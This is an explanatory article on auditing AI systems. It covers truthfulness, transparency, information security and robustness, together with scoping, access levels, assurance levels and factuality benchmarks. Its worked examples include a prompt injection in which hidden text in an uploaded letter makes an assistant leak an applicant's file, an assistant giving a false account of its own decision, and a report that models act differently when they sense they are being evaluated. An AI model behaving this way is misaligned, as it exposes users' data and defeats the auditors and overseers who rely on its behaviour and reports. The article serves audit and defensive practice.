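# Auditing AI systems for truthfulness, transparency, information security and robustness: definitions, measurements and scoring

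## What the four dimensions are and why they are kept apart

An audit of an AI system independently examines the system, or the organisation that builds or runs it, against stated claims or criteria and reports a conclusion. Auditing is older than computing. Accountants audit company books, and inspectors audit workplaces for safety. The study of AI auditing began in 2014 with *Auditing Algorithms*, an article by Christian Sandvig and colleagues. Much of the recent work concerns large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to continue the text a user gives them.

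Auditors examine truthfulness, transparency, information security and robustness, among other properties. Each of these four is a dimension, meaning a property that auditors assess and report separately. Truthfulness is how far a system's factual statements are correct. Transparency is how far outsiders can obtain and use information about a system, its developer and its outputs. Information security is the protection of training data, user data, connected systems and model weights from disclosure, theft and tampering. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Robustness is how well a system keeps its performance when inputs vary, conditions shift or someone attacks it.

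### Audits, benchmark runs and certificates

*Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) defines AI auditing as a systematic and independent process of obtaining evidence about an entity's actions or properties, evaluating it, and communicating the result to the people it concerns. The entity may be a system, an organisation, a process or some combination of these. Other researchers use a narrower definition, in which an auditor only feeds inputs to a system and studies the outputs.

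*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between verification, evaluation, assessment and audit. Verification is checking whether a specific claim is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power used in training. Evaluation is any activity that measures or characterises the properties of a system or of the organisation behind it. Assessment covers both. An audit is an assessment that a qualified party carries out systematically and on the basis of evidence, to assure others that stated information is accurate or that an organisation meets a standard.

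A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Running one produces a score, which is an evaluation but not an audit. A developer can run several benchmarks on its own model and publish only the most flattering result. An auditor may use the same benchmark, but must be independent of the developer, assess whether the test suits the claim being audited, and reach a conclusion that goes beyond the score.

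An audit also differs from certification, which, according to Mökander and colleagues, requires standards that exist before the examination starts and institutions that protect the integrity of the process. Some audits, called compliance audits, compare a system with a predefined standard. Others, called risk audits, are open-ended attempts to find out how a system works and what could go wrong with it, and these can end in a useful opinion even when there is nothing to certify.

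The term "audit" is used in different ways. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reserves it for examining the technology and uses "assurance" for examining technology and process together, partly because "audit" sounds punitive. A larger problem is that many so-called audits would not meet the definitions above. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the literature on system-level AI audits, found that most of the audits had no external, independent auditor. Over half of the documents gave the auditor no explicit role, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. More than 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals, so these figures describe a young research literature better than commercial practice. They are still a good reason to ask who audited any "audited" system and what criteria they used.

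### From a word to a finding

Suppose a city runs a language-model assistant that answers residents' questions about housing benefit, and the supplier claims that the assistant is robust. An auditor needs five stages to get from the word "robust" to a result.

1. The property. "Robust" is too wide to test, so the auditor settles on a narrower meaning: the assistant gives the same ruling on entitlement however a resident happens to phrase the question.
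2. The operationalisation, which is the step from a property in words to a procedure that yields a result. The auditor takes 200 real questions, has people write five rewordings of each that keep the meaning, and decides that a question passes only if all six answers agree.
3. The test. The auditor puts the 1,200 prompts to a particular version of the assistant and records the date and the settings.
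4. The score. 148 of the 200 questions pass, which is 74%.
5. The finding. The supplier's claim does not hold: for about a quarter of the questions, the ruling depended on the wording.

An auditor can judge a score of 74% as good or bad only by comparing it with a claim, a criterion or a consequence, so a score alone is not a finding.

Social scientists have dealt with the early stages of this process for decades, since they too have to measure things, like democracy or prejudice, that cannot be measured directly. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025) adapts a framework by the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. Its four levels are the background concept (a loose set of meanings), the systematized concept (an explicit definition), the instruments that produce measurements, and the measurements themselves. Separating these levels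 distinguishes two kinds of disagreement. People may disagree about whether robustness should mean "same ruling under rewording", or they may accept that definition and disagree about whether the 200 questions and their rewordings capture it. More data can help with the second disagreement but cannot settle the first.

A score also has to be tied to a population. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) breaks a measurement into an amount of a concept in instances drawn from a population. One of its examples is a tutoring system's average performance (the amount) in mathematical reasoning (the concept) on test questions (the instances) from a Korean standardised mathematics exam (the population). In the city's case, the population is the questions that residents actually ask. If the auditor's 200 questions came only from the website's help page,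 the 74% would be weak evidence of performance on the questions people type on their phones. The same paper describes a common shortcut in which researchers skip the definition and ask paid annotators to mark outputs as "stereotyping" or not, which leaves the annotators to supply their own definitions. This weakens construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is named for.

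### Where the set comes from

Truthfulness, information security and robustness come as a group from the 2023 proposal by Mökander and colleagues. Earlier AI audits had dealt with systems that did a single task, such as screening job applicants, but once a developer has trained a language model, other companies build many different products on it. The proposal therefore divides the work into three layers. Governance audits examine the developer's procedures, incentives and lines of responsibility. Model audits examine the model after its initial training and before anyone adapts it to a particular use. Application audits examine whether the products built on the model have a legal purpose and how they affect people over time. Results from each layer are used in the next. For instance, a model audit produces a list of limitations, and an application audit checks whether the product's designers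 took them into account.

Model audits are the awkward layer because the auditor must decide what to measure in a model that nobody has yet put to any particular use. The proposal gives three criteria for choosing characteristics. A characteristic should be socially and ethically relevant, meaning that it connects directly with the risks that language models pose. It should be predictably transferable, meaning that it affects the applications built on the model. It should also be meaningfully operationalisable, meaning that auditors can assess it with existing tools and methods.

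Four characteristics meet these criteria, in the authors' view, and each gets a one-line definition:

- Performance is how well the model functions on various tasks.
- Robustness is how well it reacts to unexpected prompts or edge cases.
- Information security is how difficult it is to extract training data from the model.
- Truthfulness is the extent to which the model can distinguish the real world from possible worlds.

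The authors add that the four are "just examples", that other characteristics may qualify, and that anyone designing an audit can amend the list. Ease of measurement shaped the list as much as importance did. Discrimination, for example, is a relevant risk, but the authors leave it mostly to application audits because what counts as unjust discrimination varies with context and jurisdiction, which makes it hard to say anything meaningful about it from the model alone. An auditor who works only from the list will examine what was measurable in 2023, which may not be what matters most for the system being audited.

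Two of the definitions also have problems. The definition of information security covers only the recovery of training data, for which the paper mentions a metric called exposure. It leaves out theft of the weights and tampering with connected systems, so an audit of a working product needs a wider definition. The definition of truthfulness describes an ability inside the model, but the test the paper suggests, a set of 817 questions called TruthfulQA, looks only at answers. A model could give the right answers because its training text contained them, without being able to tell true statements from false ones. Defining truthfulness as the correctness of a model's statements would be closer to what auditors can observe.

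Performance is background to the four dimensions because robustness means maintaining it. An auditor cannot tell how far an attack lowers a system's performance without knowing how well the system performed before.

### The other route for transparency

Transparency is missing from the list of model characteristics because, in the three-layer scheme, it belongs mainly to the governance audit. In that audit, auditors check, among other things, whether the developer's documentation is complete and open. They look for an audit trail, a chronological record of the model's development that covers its intended purpose, design choices, training data and tests. Developers usually put this information in standard documents such as model cards, which describe a model, and datasheets, which describe a dataset. The evidence consists of documents, records and interviews. Questioning the model would be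 a poor substitute, since its account of its own training would itself need checking.

Transparency also appears on lists of what makes a model trustworthy. *TrustLLM* (2024), a benchmark study by Lichao Sun, Yue Huang and colleagues, sets out principles for eight dimensions: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics, transparency and accountability. It tests 16 models on more than 30 datasets but has no tests for transparency or accountability, an omission the project page attributes to "the difficulty of benchmarking transparency and accountability". A follow-up by Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025), *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models*, tests language models for the other six dimensions and for advanced AI risk, but also has no transparency test.

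Benchmark programs cannot score transparency because they score a model's replies to prompts, and transparency depends mostly on what the developer has disclosed. The dimension is still important. *Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Xi and colleagues, 2025) found that transparency, explainability and reliability were the terms that authors most often associated with trustworthiness.

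Transparency also differs from auditor access. A developer might open its files to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement and publish nothing. The audit could be thorough, but the system would still rate badly for transparency. Brundage and colleagues consider some such secrecy legitimate, because certain details are commercially sensitive or would help attackers, and they want auditors to have deep access for that reason.

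Privacy on the TrustLLM list only partly overlaps with information security. One privacy test checks whether models disclose information from about 500,000 emails by Enron employees, which is a security matter, but another compares a model's judgements about the proper use of private information with people's. A high privacy score is therefore weak evidence that an attacker could not obtain the data.

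### Why four results and not one

Suppose the auditor has finished testing the city's assistant. It answers 95 of 100 benefit questions correctly, but a tester who asks in the right way can get another resident's name and rent arrears. As before, rewording changes the ruling for a quarter of the questions. The supplier has published no documentation.

A single mark might be the average of 95 for truthfulness, 40 for information security, 74 for robustness and 5 for transparency, which is 53.5. If the supplier then writes decent documentation and the transparency mark rises to 65, the average rises to 68.5, even though the assistant still discloses residents' rent arrears. Averaging lets a gain in one dimension offset a failure in another, but better documentation doesn't help a resident whose data leaked. With four separate results, the city can see what to repair.

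Published scores follow the same pattern. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026) reports scores for a small language model, Gemma-1.1-7B, and five pruned models, which had some of their weights removed so that they need fewer resources to run. Three of the six models scored as follows, in per cent. Wanda and SparseGPT are pruning methods.

| Measure | Gemma-1.1-7B | 4:8-Wanda | Unstructured-SparseGPT |
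|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 60.13 | 52.70 | 58.40 |
| Fairness | 44.73 | 54.50 | 38.43 |
| Robustness | 68.90 | 63.57 | 63.84 |
| Ethics | 82.19 | 74.87 | 81.12 |
| Overall | 63.99 | 61.41 | 60.45 |

The overall score is the plain average of the other four. 4:8-Wanda ranks second of the six models overall because its fairness score, the highest of the six, makes up for its privacy score, the lowest. An older comparison, *DecodingTrust* (2023), found a similar split. GPT-4 did best on all three robustness measures and Llama 2 did best on privacy, fairness, toxicity and stereotype bias, so which of the two was more trustworthy depended on which risks worried the buyer.

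*TrustLLM* reports that trustworthiness and general capability tend to rise together across 16 models, which gives some support for using a single score. One score would be enough if all these qualities rose together closely enough, but a tendency across 16 models doesn't guarantee that the model being audited follows it.

The unclear borders between dimensions are a more serious worry. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *From Interpretability to Control*, had one person and two language models sort 144 research papers by the dimension of trust they addressed. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models' kappas with the human were both about 0.88 for privacy, but 0.75 and 0.71 for robustness, and only 0.65 and 0.67 for truthfulness. This is indirect evidence about audits, because the labels were applied to papers,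 but audits can raise the same difficulty. If the city's assistant gives a false answer to a reworded question, auditors could count the error as a failure of truthfulness or of robustness. They have to decide which before they start counting, or the same error may turn up in both results or in neither.

### Eighteen definitions

All of this assumes the words have reasonably stable meanings, and they may not. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues collected 2,006 publications from 2019 to early 2025 on trust or ethics in language models and generative AI, and read by hand the 68 whose abstracts contained a word beginning with "trust". They found 18 different definitions and no consensus. In one paper, trustworthiness means fitness for direct use in the real world, even under attack. In another, it means the ability to avoid false answers by recognising when the evidence is insufficient. Elsewhere,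 trust means a person's willingness to be vulnerable to someone else.

The count probably overstates the disagreement, because some of the definitions describe a property of a system and others describe an attitude of the person using it, so the two kinds do not compete. Many of the papers borrow from an account of trust within organisations by Roger Mayer and colleagues, whose components are ability, benevolence and integrity. One paper in the collection objects that ascribing benevolence to software risks treating it as a person. In another respect the count understates the problem, because the reviewers could get no usable definition from the other 50 of the 68 papers, though some of these were behind a paywall.

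An auditor can avoid part of the problem by reporting only on the narrower dimensions and never on "trustworthiness", but the narrower terms have the same problem to a lesser degree. Mökander and colleagues concede that philosophers disagree about truth itself, but argue that courts settle disputes about truth and falsehood every day with workable rules. That answer is fair for a single audit but helps less with comparisons between audits, since existing frameworks differ in scope, metrics and method, according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025). One auditor may define robustness as resistance to attack and another as equal performance across groups of people, and both may report that a system is robust. Even when the definition is fixed, auditors have to report the scoring rule with the score. If the auditor of the city's assistant had passed every question on which five of the six answers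 agreed, the same 1,200 replies might have given 90% instead of 74%.

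## Setting the scope: what is audited, with what access, and which finding counts where

An audit of the city's housing-benefit assistant could examine at least three things: the language model, which a large developer trained; the application that the supplier built around it; and the supplier itself, including its staff, servers and working practices. Before running any test, the auditor has to choose one of these and decide which claim to check, what threat or use to assume, which version to test and when, and which events will make the finding lapse.

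### The object

What to audit depends on the question, and some assessors sell audits of different objects separately. The British Standards Institution, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, has a scheme that tests finished language-model applications for qualities such as correct answers and factual consistency. These tests include the effects of the customer's own data, prompts and filters. Another scheme assesses how a developer manages the risks of one product, and an older one certifies a company's overall management of AI against the standard ISO/IEC 42001. The city needs the test of the application, because a company can hold the management certificate and still sell an assistant that gives wrong answers about entitlement.

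An auditor who examines only part of a system may make what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, which is to assess the part correctly but draw a wrong conclusion about the whole. They describe four ways this happens. The supplier may run several versions of the assistant, and the auditor may see only the best behaved. Someone may loosen a filter or connect a new tool without changing the model. Parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat contributes to harm once other software chains many of its actions. A company may secure its public interface but fail to properly protect the servers that hold the model's weights.

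They conclude that the whole company is the most important level of analysis. This is a strong argument about risk, but a wider audit target is also harder to measure. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel warns that each step from a model to a system to several interacting systems adds "a lot more sources of variance" to the result. A sensible compromise for the city is to test the application and ask the supplier which other versions exist, who can change the settings, and where residents' records are stored.

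### The claim, the threat and the expiry date

Third-party assessments can confirm a developer's claims, according to the *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the large developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But an assessment can confirm a claim only if the claim is specific enough that a test could show it to be false. "The assistant is secure" is too vague to test, whereas a tester could disprove "Nobody can obtain another resident's records by chatting with the assistant" by obtaining such a record. Brundage and colleagues observe that outside assessors of the most advanced systems check few specific claims, partly because companies seldom make claims specific enough to check. If the supplier offers only a vague claim, the auditor should write a specific one and get the supplier's agreement to it before testing.

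The threat or use is an assumption about who is using the system, what they want and how hard they will try. A resident who mistypes a postcode, a nosy neighbour with a free hour and a criminal group with money each require a different test. The neighbour probably has one account, but the group may have hundreds and can split a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces across them, which a test from a single account would miss. Brundage and colleagues report that companies and evaluators do not usually publish a substantive account of the threats they assumed. Without one, a reader cannot tell whether a system that "resisted attack" was tested against someone like the neighbour or something like the criminal group.

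The version includes the supplier's standing instructions, the filters, the connected tools and the data sources as well as the model's name, since a change in any of them can change the result. Evaluators have found that model providers update models in the middle of an evaluation, or substitute weaker ones without notice when their servers are overloaded. An auditor can guard against this by comparing the statistical pattern of the tested model's outputs with that of the model in public use.

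Findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse when one no longer holds. They would set how often each thing is checked by how fast it changes, with a deep review of governance once or twice a year, a fresh review after a release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring of whatever changes daily. They concede that the field has not agreed on how large a change should trigger a new audit. The auditor can still name in advance the events that would make a finding lapse. For example, if the supplier lets the assistant send emails, the finding about leaks lapses that day, but the finding about how the supplier vets its staff still holds.

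### Access from the outside in

The outermost level of access is public information, which consists of the developer's published reports, regulatory filings, research papers and users' complaints. Anyone can audit from these, but the developer chooses what to disclose.

The next level is black-box access, in which the auditor sends inputs to the product and studies its outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this as the minimum for an audit because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system, whatever is inside it. The paper goes too far in saying that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. The provider may have swapped the model, and the model may behave differently under test. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that models now recognise their situation so well that evaluators are losing the ability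 to see how they act when they believe nobody is watching.

Deeper access covers the model's internals and the records of its development. Gray-box access gives a partial view, such as the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer. White-box access covers the model's weights and its activations, which are the numbers it computes as it runs. "Outside-the-box" access covers training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. According to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), white-box access lets auditors mount stronger attacks, interpret the model more thoroughly and train it further to see what it could be made to do. Outside-the-box access lets them examine how the developer worked and target their tests better.

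Innermost are staff and facilities. The auditor interviews people, sits in on meetings, follows a procedure from start to finish and inspects the machines.

The four dimensions do not benefit equally from each step inwards.

| Access | Truthfulness | Transparency | Information security | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public information | The developer's own scores, but no means of checking them | Most of the dimension, but not whether the published information is true | Stated policies and known incidents, but not current practice | Reported test results, but often not the method |
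| Queries to the product | The share of correct answers, but not whether the model met the questions in training | Whether the product names its sources and limits, but not how its developer built it | Whether replies disclose protected data, but not how the company stores its weights | Failures under rewording and attack, but not the absence of worse ones |
| Internals and training records | Whether test questions were in the training data, but not the answers to questions nobody has tried | Whether publications match the records, but not whether the records are complete | Access logs, and whether a leaked text is real training data, but not copying that left no trace | Stronger attacks, and behaviour with safeguards off, but not every possible attack |
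| Staff and facilities | Whether the developer published only its best scores, but nothing new about the answers | Whether anyone left out systems or incidents, so far as staff are candid | Whether people follow the rules and who can reach the machines, but not a well-hidden theft | Whether the tested settings are the ones in use, but not how the system meets a new kind of attack |

Transparency differs from the other three properties because an auditor can measure it from outside the company, and needs internal access only to check that what the developer published is true. Information security mostly requires internal access. For example, an auditor can't find out by chatting with a model whether an employee could copy its weights to a USB stick and leave with them. An audit report should therefore state the access behind each of the four results, because a single statement for the whole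 audit would make the security result look better founded than it is.

Auditors also need enough time with a model. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted says that at least 20 are often necessary. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) defines three levels of outside access and describes the second as feasible for companies today. The third level, which is experimental, could include access to activations and custom training, and would probably need more than 20 business days.

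### The frontier AI auditing proposal

Brundage and colleagues published the most detailed scheme for combining these choices in January 2026. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, released it when he launched AVERI, his nonprofit for promoting independent audits. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that the AI Underwriting Company is one of AVERI's funders. The company has an obvious use for audits, and two of its staff co-wrote the paper. The proposal covers frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best.

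It covers four categories of risk:

- Intentional misuse is the use of a system by malicious people, for example to attack computers or commit fraud.
- Unintended system behaviour is conduct that neither developer nor user wanted and that could cause large-scale harm, such as deleting critical files.
- Information security covers theft of weights, research or customer data, and sabotage of the system.
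- Emergent social phenomena are harms that arise between people and systems, such as emotional dependence.

For each category, auditors would verify the company's claims and compare its practice with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The list covered the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents, except those that did not involve frontier AI, such as incidents with self-driving cars, and those without very significant harm, such as invented citations in a book on machine learning. The second exception matters for truthfulness because most false statements each do little harm, so an audit with this scope could miss the errors that worry the city. Transparency is not a risk category, though auditors would read the public documents as evidence.

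The audit examines the whole organisation through its models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance. Hardware is included because unaccounted-for computing power may indicate an undisclosed training run. The scheme covers only model developers, so it excludes the city's supplier, which builds on someone else's model. According to the paper, an audit of such a company would be fully credible only if the underlying model had been audited too.

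Four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how confident the auditor is, not how good the company is. An auditor could be highly confident that the safeguards are very poor.

An AAL-1 (limited assurance) audit takes between a few weeks and a few months and covers one system. The auditor queries several versions of the system, reads a limited set of internal documents and interviews key staff. This can reveal dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps between policies and documents. The auditor relies on the company's own statements for much else.

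AAL-2 (moderate assurance) adds months of work, gray-box access, records of past incidents and interviews across departments. Auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests, so they can catch negligence and cherry-picked results. They still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them and that their sample is representative.

AAL-3 (high assurance) adds white-box access to all models, monitoring over several years and the authority to examine anything. An audit at this level should detect most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs, but might miss deception that compromises the monitoring itself.

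AAL-4, very high assurance, is for cases where the company will cheat if it can. It adds hardware that certifies its own state cryptographically, unannounced inspections, bounties for whistleblowers and several audit teams that share no dependencies. Intended uses include verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

The paper estimates the cost, with "very high uncertainty", at $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for AAL-3 and AAL-4. It recommends AAL-1 now for all frontier AI and a move to AAL-2 soon for the most advanced developers. The paper is not quite consistent on feasibility. Its summary calls both AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, while the main text calls AAL-3 at least very difficult and only AAL-4 infeasible. It suggests that AAL-3 could become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments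 begin soon.

Audit practice was uneven by September 2026. SecureBio's four days fell well short of the weeks that even AAL-1 usually takes. That month Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access like an employee's, which Brundage and colleagues list as one way to achieve continuous monitoring. That access alone does not meet AAL-3, which also requires several auditors and payment from someone other than the company under audit. There is also no agreed minimum. California has asked a group of experts whether to set standards for an adequate audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

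### Which finding counts where

The scope also has to define where one dimension ends and the next begins. The best-known catalogue of measures, the *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), is little help with this. It divides robustness, security and safety into separate objectives, while the OECD (2024) recommendations on AI treat "robustness, security and safety" as a single principle. The OECD does not vet the catalogue's entries, and one set of metrics is presented as measuring robustness, accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability, all from the Lorenz curve, which economists use to show how unevenly income is shared across a population.

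Helmer, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage of LLM Trustworthiness Metrics in the Current Tool Landscape*, found that the OECD's catalogue lists 11 objectives without specifically describing what any of them covers. They gathered 43 metrics for monitoring language models and sorted them by objective. Among the objectives with any metrics, the counts range from 4 for privacy to 28 for robustness. The counts total 100, so the average metric has more than two labels. Hallucination, the invention of false facts, comes under robustness, although many auditors would have looked for it under truthfulness. No metric counts towards digital security, even though the list includes a test for prompt injection and a detector of disclosed information. Only 17 of the metrics and their labels come from the catalogue, and the researchers labelled the other 26 themselves. This weakens the result as a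 criticism of the OECD, but it also shows how careful people assign labels when the objectives have no stated limits.

An auditor can design some overlaps away. The truthfulness score for the city's assistant can use only the original wording of each question, and the robustness score only the comparison between wordings. A false answer to a reworded question then counts once, under robustness. For events that no one planned for, four rules will settle most cases if the auditor adopts them before testing:

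1. Write each event down once, in plain terms, before classifying it: what went in, what came out, and on which version.
2. Score it under the dimension that describes the result, whatever the cause. If two dimensions fit equally well, choose the one whose claim the audit set out to check.
3. Under any other dimension, enter a cross-reference without a score. A second score needs a second fact, with evidence of its own.
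4. Treat missing information as missing. It is not proof that the thing it would have described is bad.

Suppose a resident uploads a letter containing hidden text that instructs the assistant to send the previous applicant's file to an outside address, and the assistant obeys. This is a prompt injection, which could count under either robustness or security. Because protected data left the system, the event counts under information security, with a cross-reference under robustness. If the hidden text had only made the assistant miscalculate the benefit, without leaking data, the event would count under robustness. The classification can depend on how security is defined. In their glossary, Brundage and colleagues define security broadly enough to include hijacking a system to cause harm, whereas their definition of information security centres on theft, privacy and sabotage.

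An auditor who repeats the test can count the same failure twice. Suppose 50 letters contain hidden instructions, the assistant obeys 12 of them, and 5 of those 12 lead to a leak. If the report lists 12 failures under robustness and 5 under information security, readers may see 17 failures where there were 12. The two results will also look like independent evidence against the supplier, although they share a cause, and a single repair will look like progress in both categories. Under the rules, 5 events count under information security and the other 7 under robustness. Because 7 in 50 understates how often the assistant obeyed, the robustness entry should also give the full rate: 12 of 50 obeyed, 7 scored here, 5 scored under information security.

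A false account of the model's own reasoning is harder to classify. The assistant refuses a claim and explains that the applicant's savings are too high, but when the auditor submits the same application with a different postcode, the assistant approves it. The explanation was false or, at best, left out the deciding factor. An incorrect factual statement would normally count under truthfulness, but this one also prevents the resident from learning how the system reached its decision, which is a matter of transparency. The claim under audit determines which category applies. If the supplier sold the explanations as the way for residents to understand decisions, the event counts under transparency. If the assistant gives no explanation at all, the failure counts only under transparency, because the assistant has made no false statement.

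In the last case, a developer says nothing in public about how it guards its weights. That counts against it under transparency, as it would in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores what developers disclose. The security result stays at "not examined", because a developer that says nothing may still have excellent security. If the developer then shows the auditor its controls in confidence and they are good, it correctly gets a poor result for transparency and a good one for security. If it refuses without an adequate reason, Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, and hold the refusal against the company. A mark against security is then not double counting, because the refusal is separate from the public silence. The auditor should label that mark as an inference so that readers don't mistake it for a weakness that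 someone found.

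## Measuring truthfulness

Suppose that nobody with more than £16,000 in savings can claim housing benefit, and that a resident asks the city's assistant what the limit is. An auditor can ask four different questions about the reply:

- Is it correct? "£16,000" is correct and "£10,000" is not.
- Does the system abstain when it does not know? To abstain is to decline to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". An assistant that lacks the figure should do this instead of making one up.
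- Does the reply follow from the supplied source? If the supplier loaded an old leaflet that gives the limit as £10,000, an assistant that repeats the leaflet gives a grounded answer, meaning one that its source supports, but the answer is false.
- Does the system say what it believes? Suppose the assistant answers "£16,000" whenever someone asks neutrally, but "£10,000" when its instructions press it to keep claims down. That is a failure of honesty. An assistant that answers "£10,000" in both cases is honest but wrong.

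A system can do well on one of these and badly on the others, so the supplier's claim determines which test to use.

### TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), the test that Mökander and colleagues suggested in 2023, is now mainly of historical interest. It has 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a misconception or superstition. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 gave a true but useless reply about mirrors being glass, while the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions and a human participant on 94%. The largest models were generally the least truthful, probably because a model that imitates human writing more closely also imitates more of its popular errors.

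The test has several weaknesses as audit evidence. "No comment" counts as a truthful answer, so a system that refused every question would score 100%. Lin and colleagues therefore also scored whether answers were informative. When answers had to be both truthful and informative, the best model's score fell to 21% and the human's to 87%. They also designed the questions around GPT-3. They discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437, and used what they had learned to write another 380. The score therefore partly reflects the weaknesses of one 2020 model. Two outside checkers disagreed with 6% to 7% of the answer key, although some of these disagreements were probably the checkers' own mistakes.

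Larger models used to do worse on TruthfulQA, but *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) notes that scores now rise with size. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) counts it among the tests on which modern models score too well to be distinguished. The questions also circulate as training material. In *Towards Lightweight Reliability*, Siddiqui, Ononto and colleagues (2026) trained on 600 of them and tested on the other 217. That is a proper use of the data, but an auditor can't assume that a new model hasn't been trained on the questions.

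### Short-answer tests

Most tests of factual knowledge now use questions answered by a single name, date or number, because such answers are easy to mark. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. A paid annotator wrote each question to have one undisputed, unchanging answer, and could keep it only if at least one of four replies from OpenAI's models was wrong. A second annotator then answered independently, and the question stayed in the set if the two answers matched. A third annotator answered a sample of 1,000 questions, and the researchers estimated from the disagreements that about 3% of the set was faulty.

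A language model marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A wrong answer is marked incorrect even if it is hedged, so "it may be James, but check" is incorrect if the name is not James. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and 60.8% incorrectly, and did not attempt 1.0%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and 36.1% incorrectly, and did not attempt 35.0%.

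SimpleQA had faults that its makers' checks missed. It contained 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and about a third of all its questions asked for a date. Haas and colleagues at Google cut it to 1,000 questions and called the result SimpleQA Verified. They removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics, resolved conflicts between sources and allowed a range for numerical answers. They also dropped 809 questions because the publishers of the source pages restrict AI companies' use of their sites, which is a reasonable ground for removal but unrelated to measurement.

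After the balancing, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54.0 on SimpleQA's F-score (explained below). The researchers then removed ambiguous items, corrected answers and accepted ranges, which raised the score to 58.4, so some of the model's apparent errors had been errors in the test. Finally, they discarded the easiest questions to leave room for improvement, and the score fell to 55.6. Because SimpleQA Verified uses questions selected for being hard, 55.6 does not measure how reliable a resident would find the model in ordinary use.

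Other tests take their questions from different sources. One part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) uses questions that interest many users and whose answers Wikipedia supports, although it too keeps only those that challenge models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, built *AA-Omniscience*, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated system writes the questions from authoritative publications. The model is told that it should answer only if it is confident and that abstaining is better than a wrong answer.

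*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) reports newer scores from three runs of SimpleQA Verified in August 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with no documents to consult and its reasoning mode off, got 28.6% of the questions right, abstained on 16.0% and got about 55% wrong. A recent model can therefore still answer most hard factual questions wrongly when it has to rely on memory. These rates give GPT-5.4 an F-score of about 31, far below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 55.6 a year earlier. The difference doesn't show that models have got worse, because the prompts, the marking and probably the reasoning settings differed.

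None of these tests covers housing benefit, so the city's auditor can use their method but not their scores. The auditor should collect real questions that have one correct answer, have two benefits officers answer each independently, and mark the assistant's replies in the same three categories. The questions should be in the languages residents use. *Jais 3* (2026), which presents a family of Arabic-centred models, reports that the developers had to make an Arabic version of SimpleQA Verified. When they checked existing Arabic tests, they found an answer key that gave NATO 15 members instead of 32.

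### Why the scoring rule matters

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a system answers correctly. Abstentions and wrong answers both score zero, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* rewards guessing. A model with no information about someone's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it, so guessing gives it a slightly higher expected score than abstaining. If two models have the same knowledge, one that always guesses when unsure will therefore score higher on accuracy than one that abstains.

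"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for saying "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but an abstention may still score lower than an answer rated "fair" that contains invented facts. Since developers tune their models to do well on such tests, the paper concludes that the tests help hallucination persist. It recommends changing how the main benchmarks score answers, because adding a few hallucination tests would not outweigh them.

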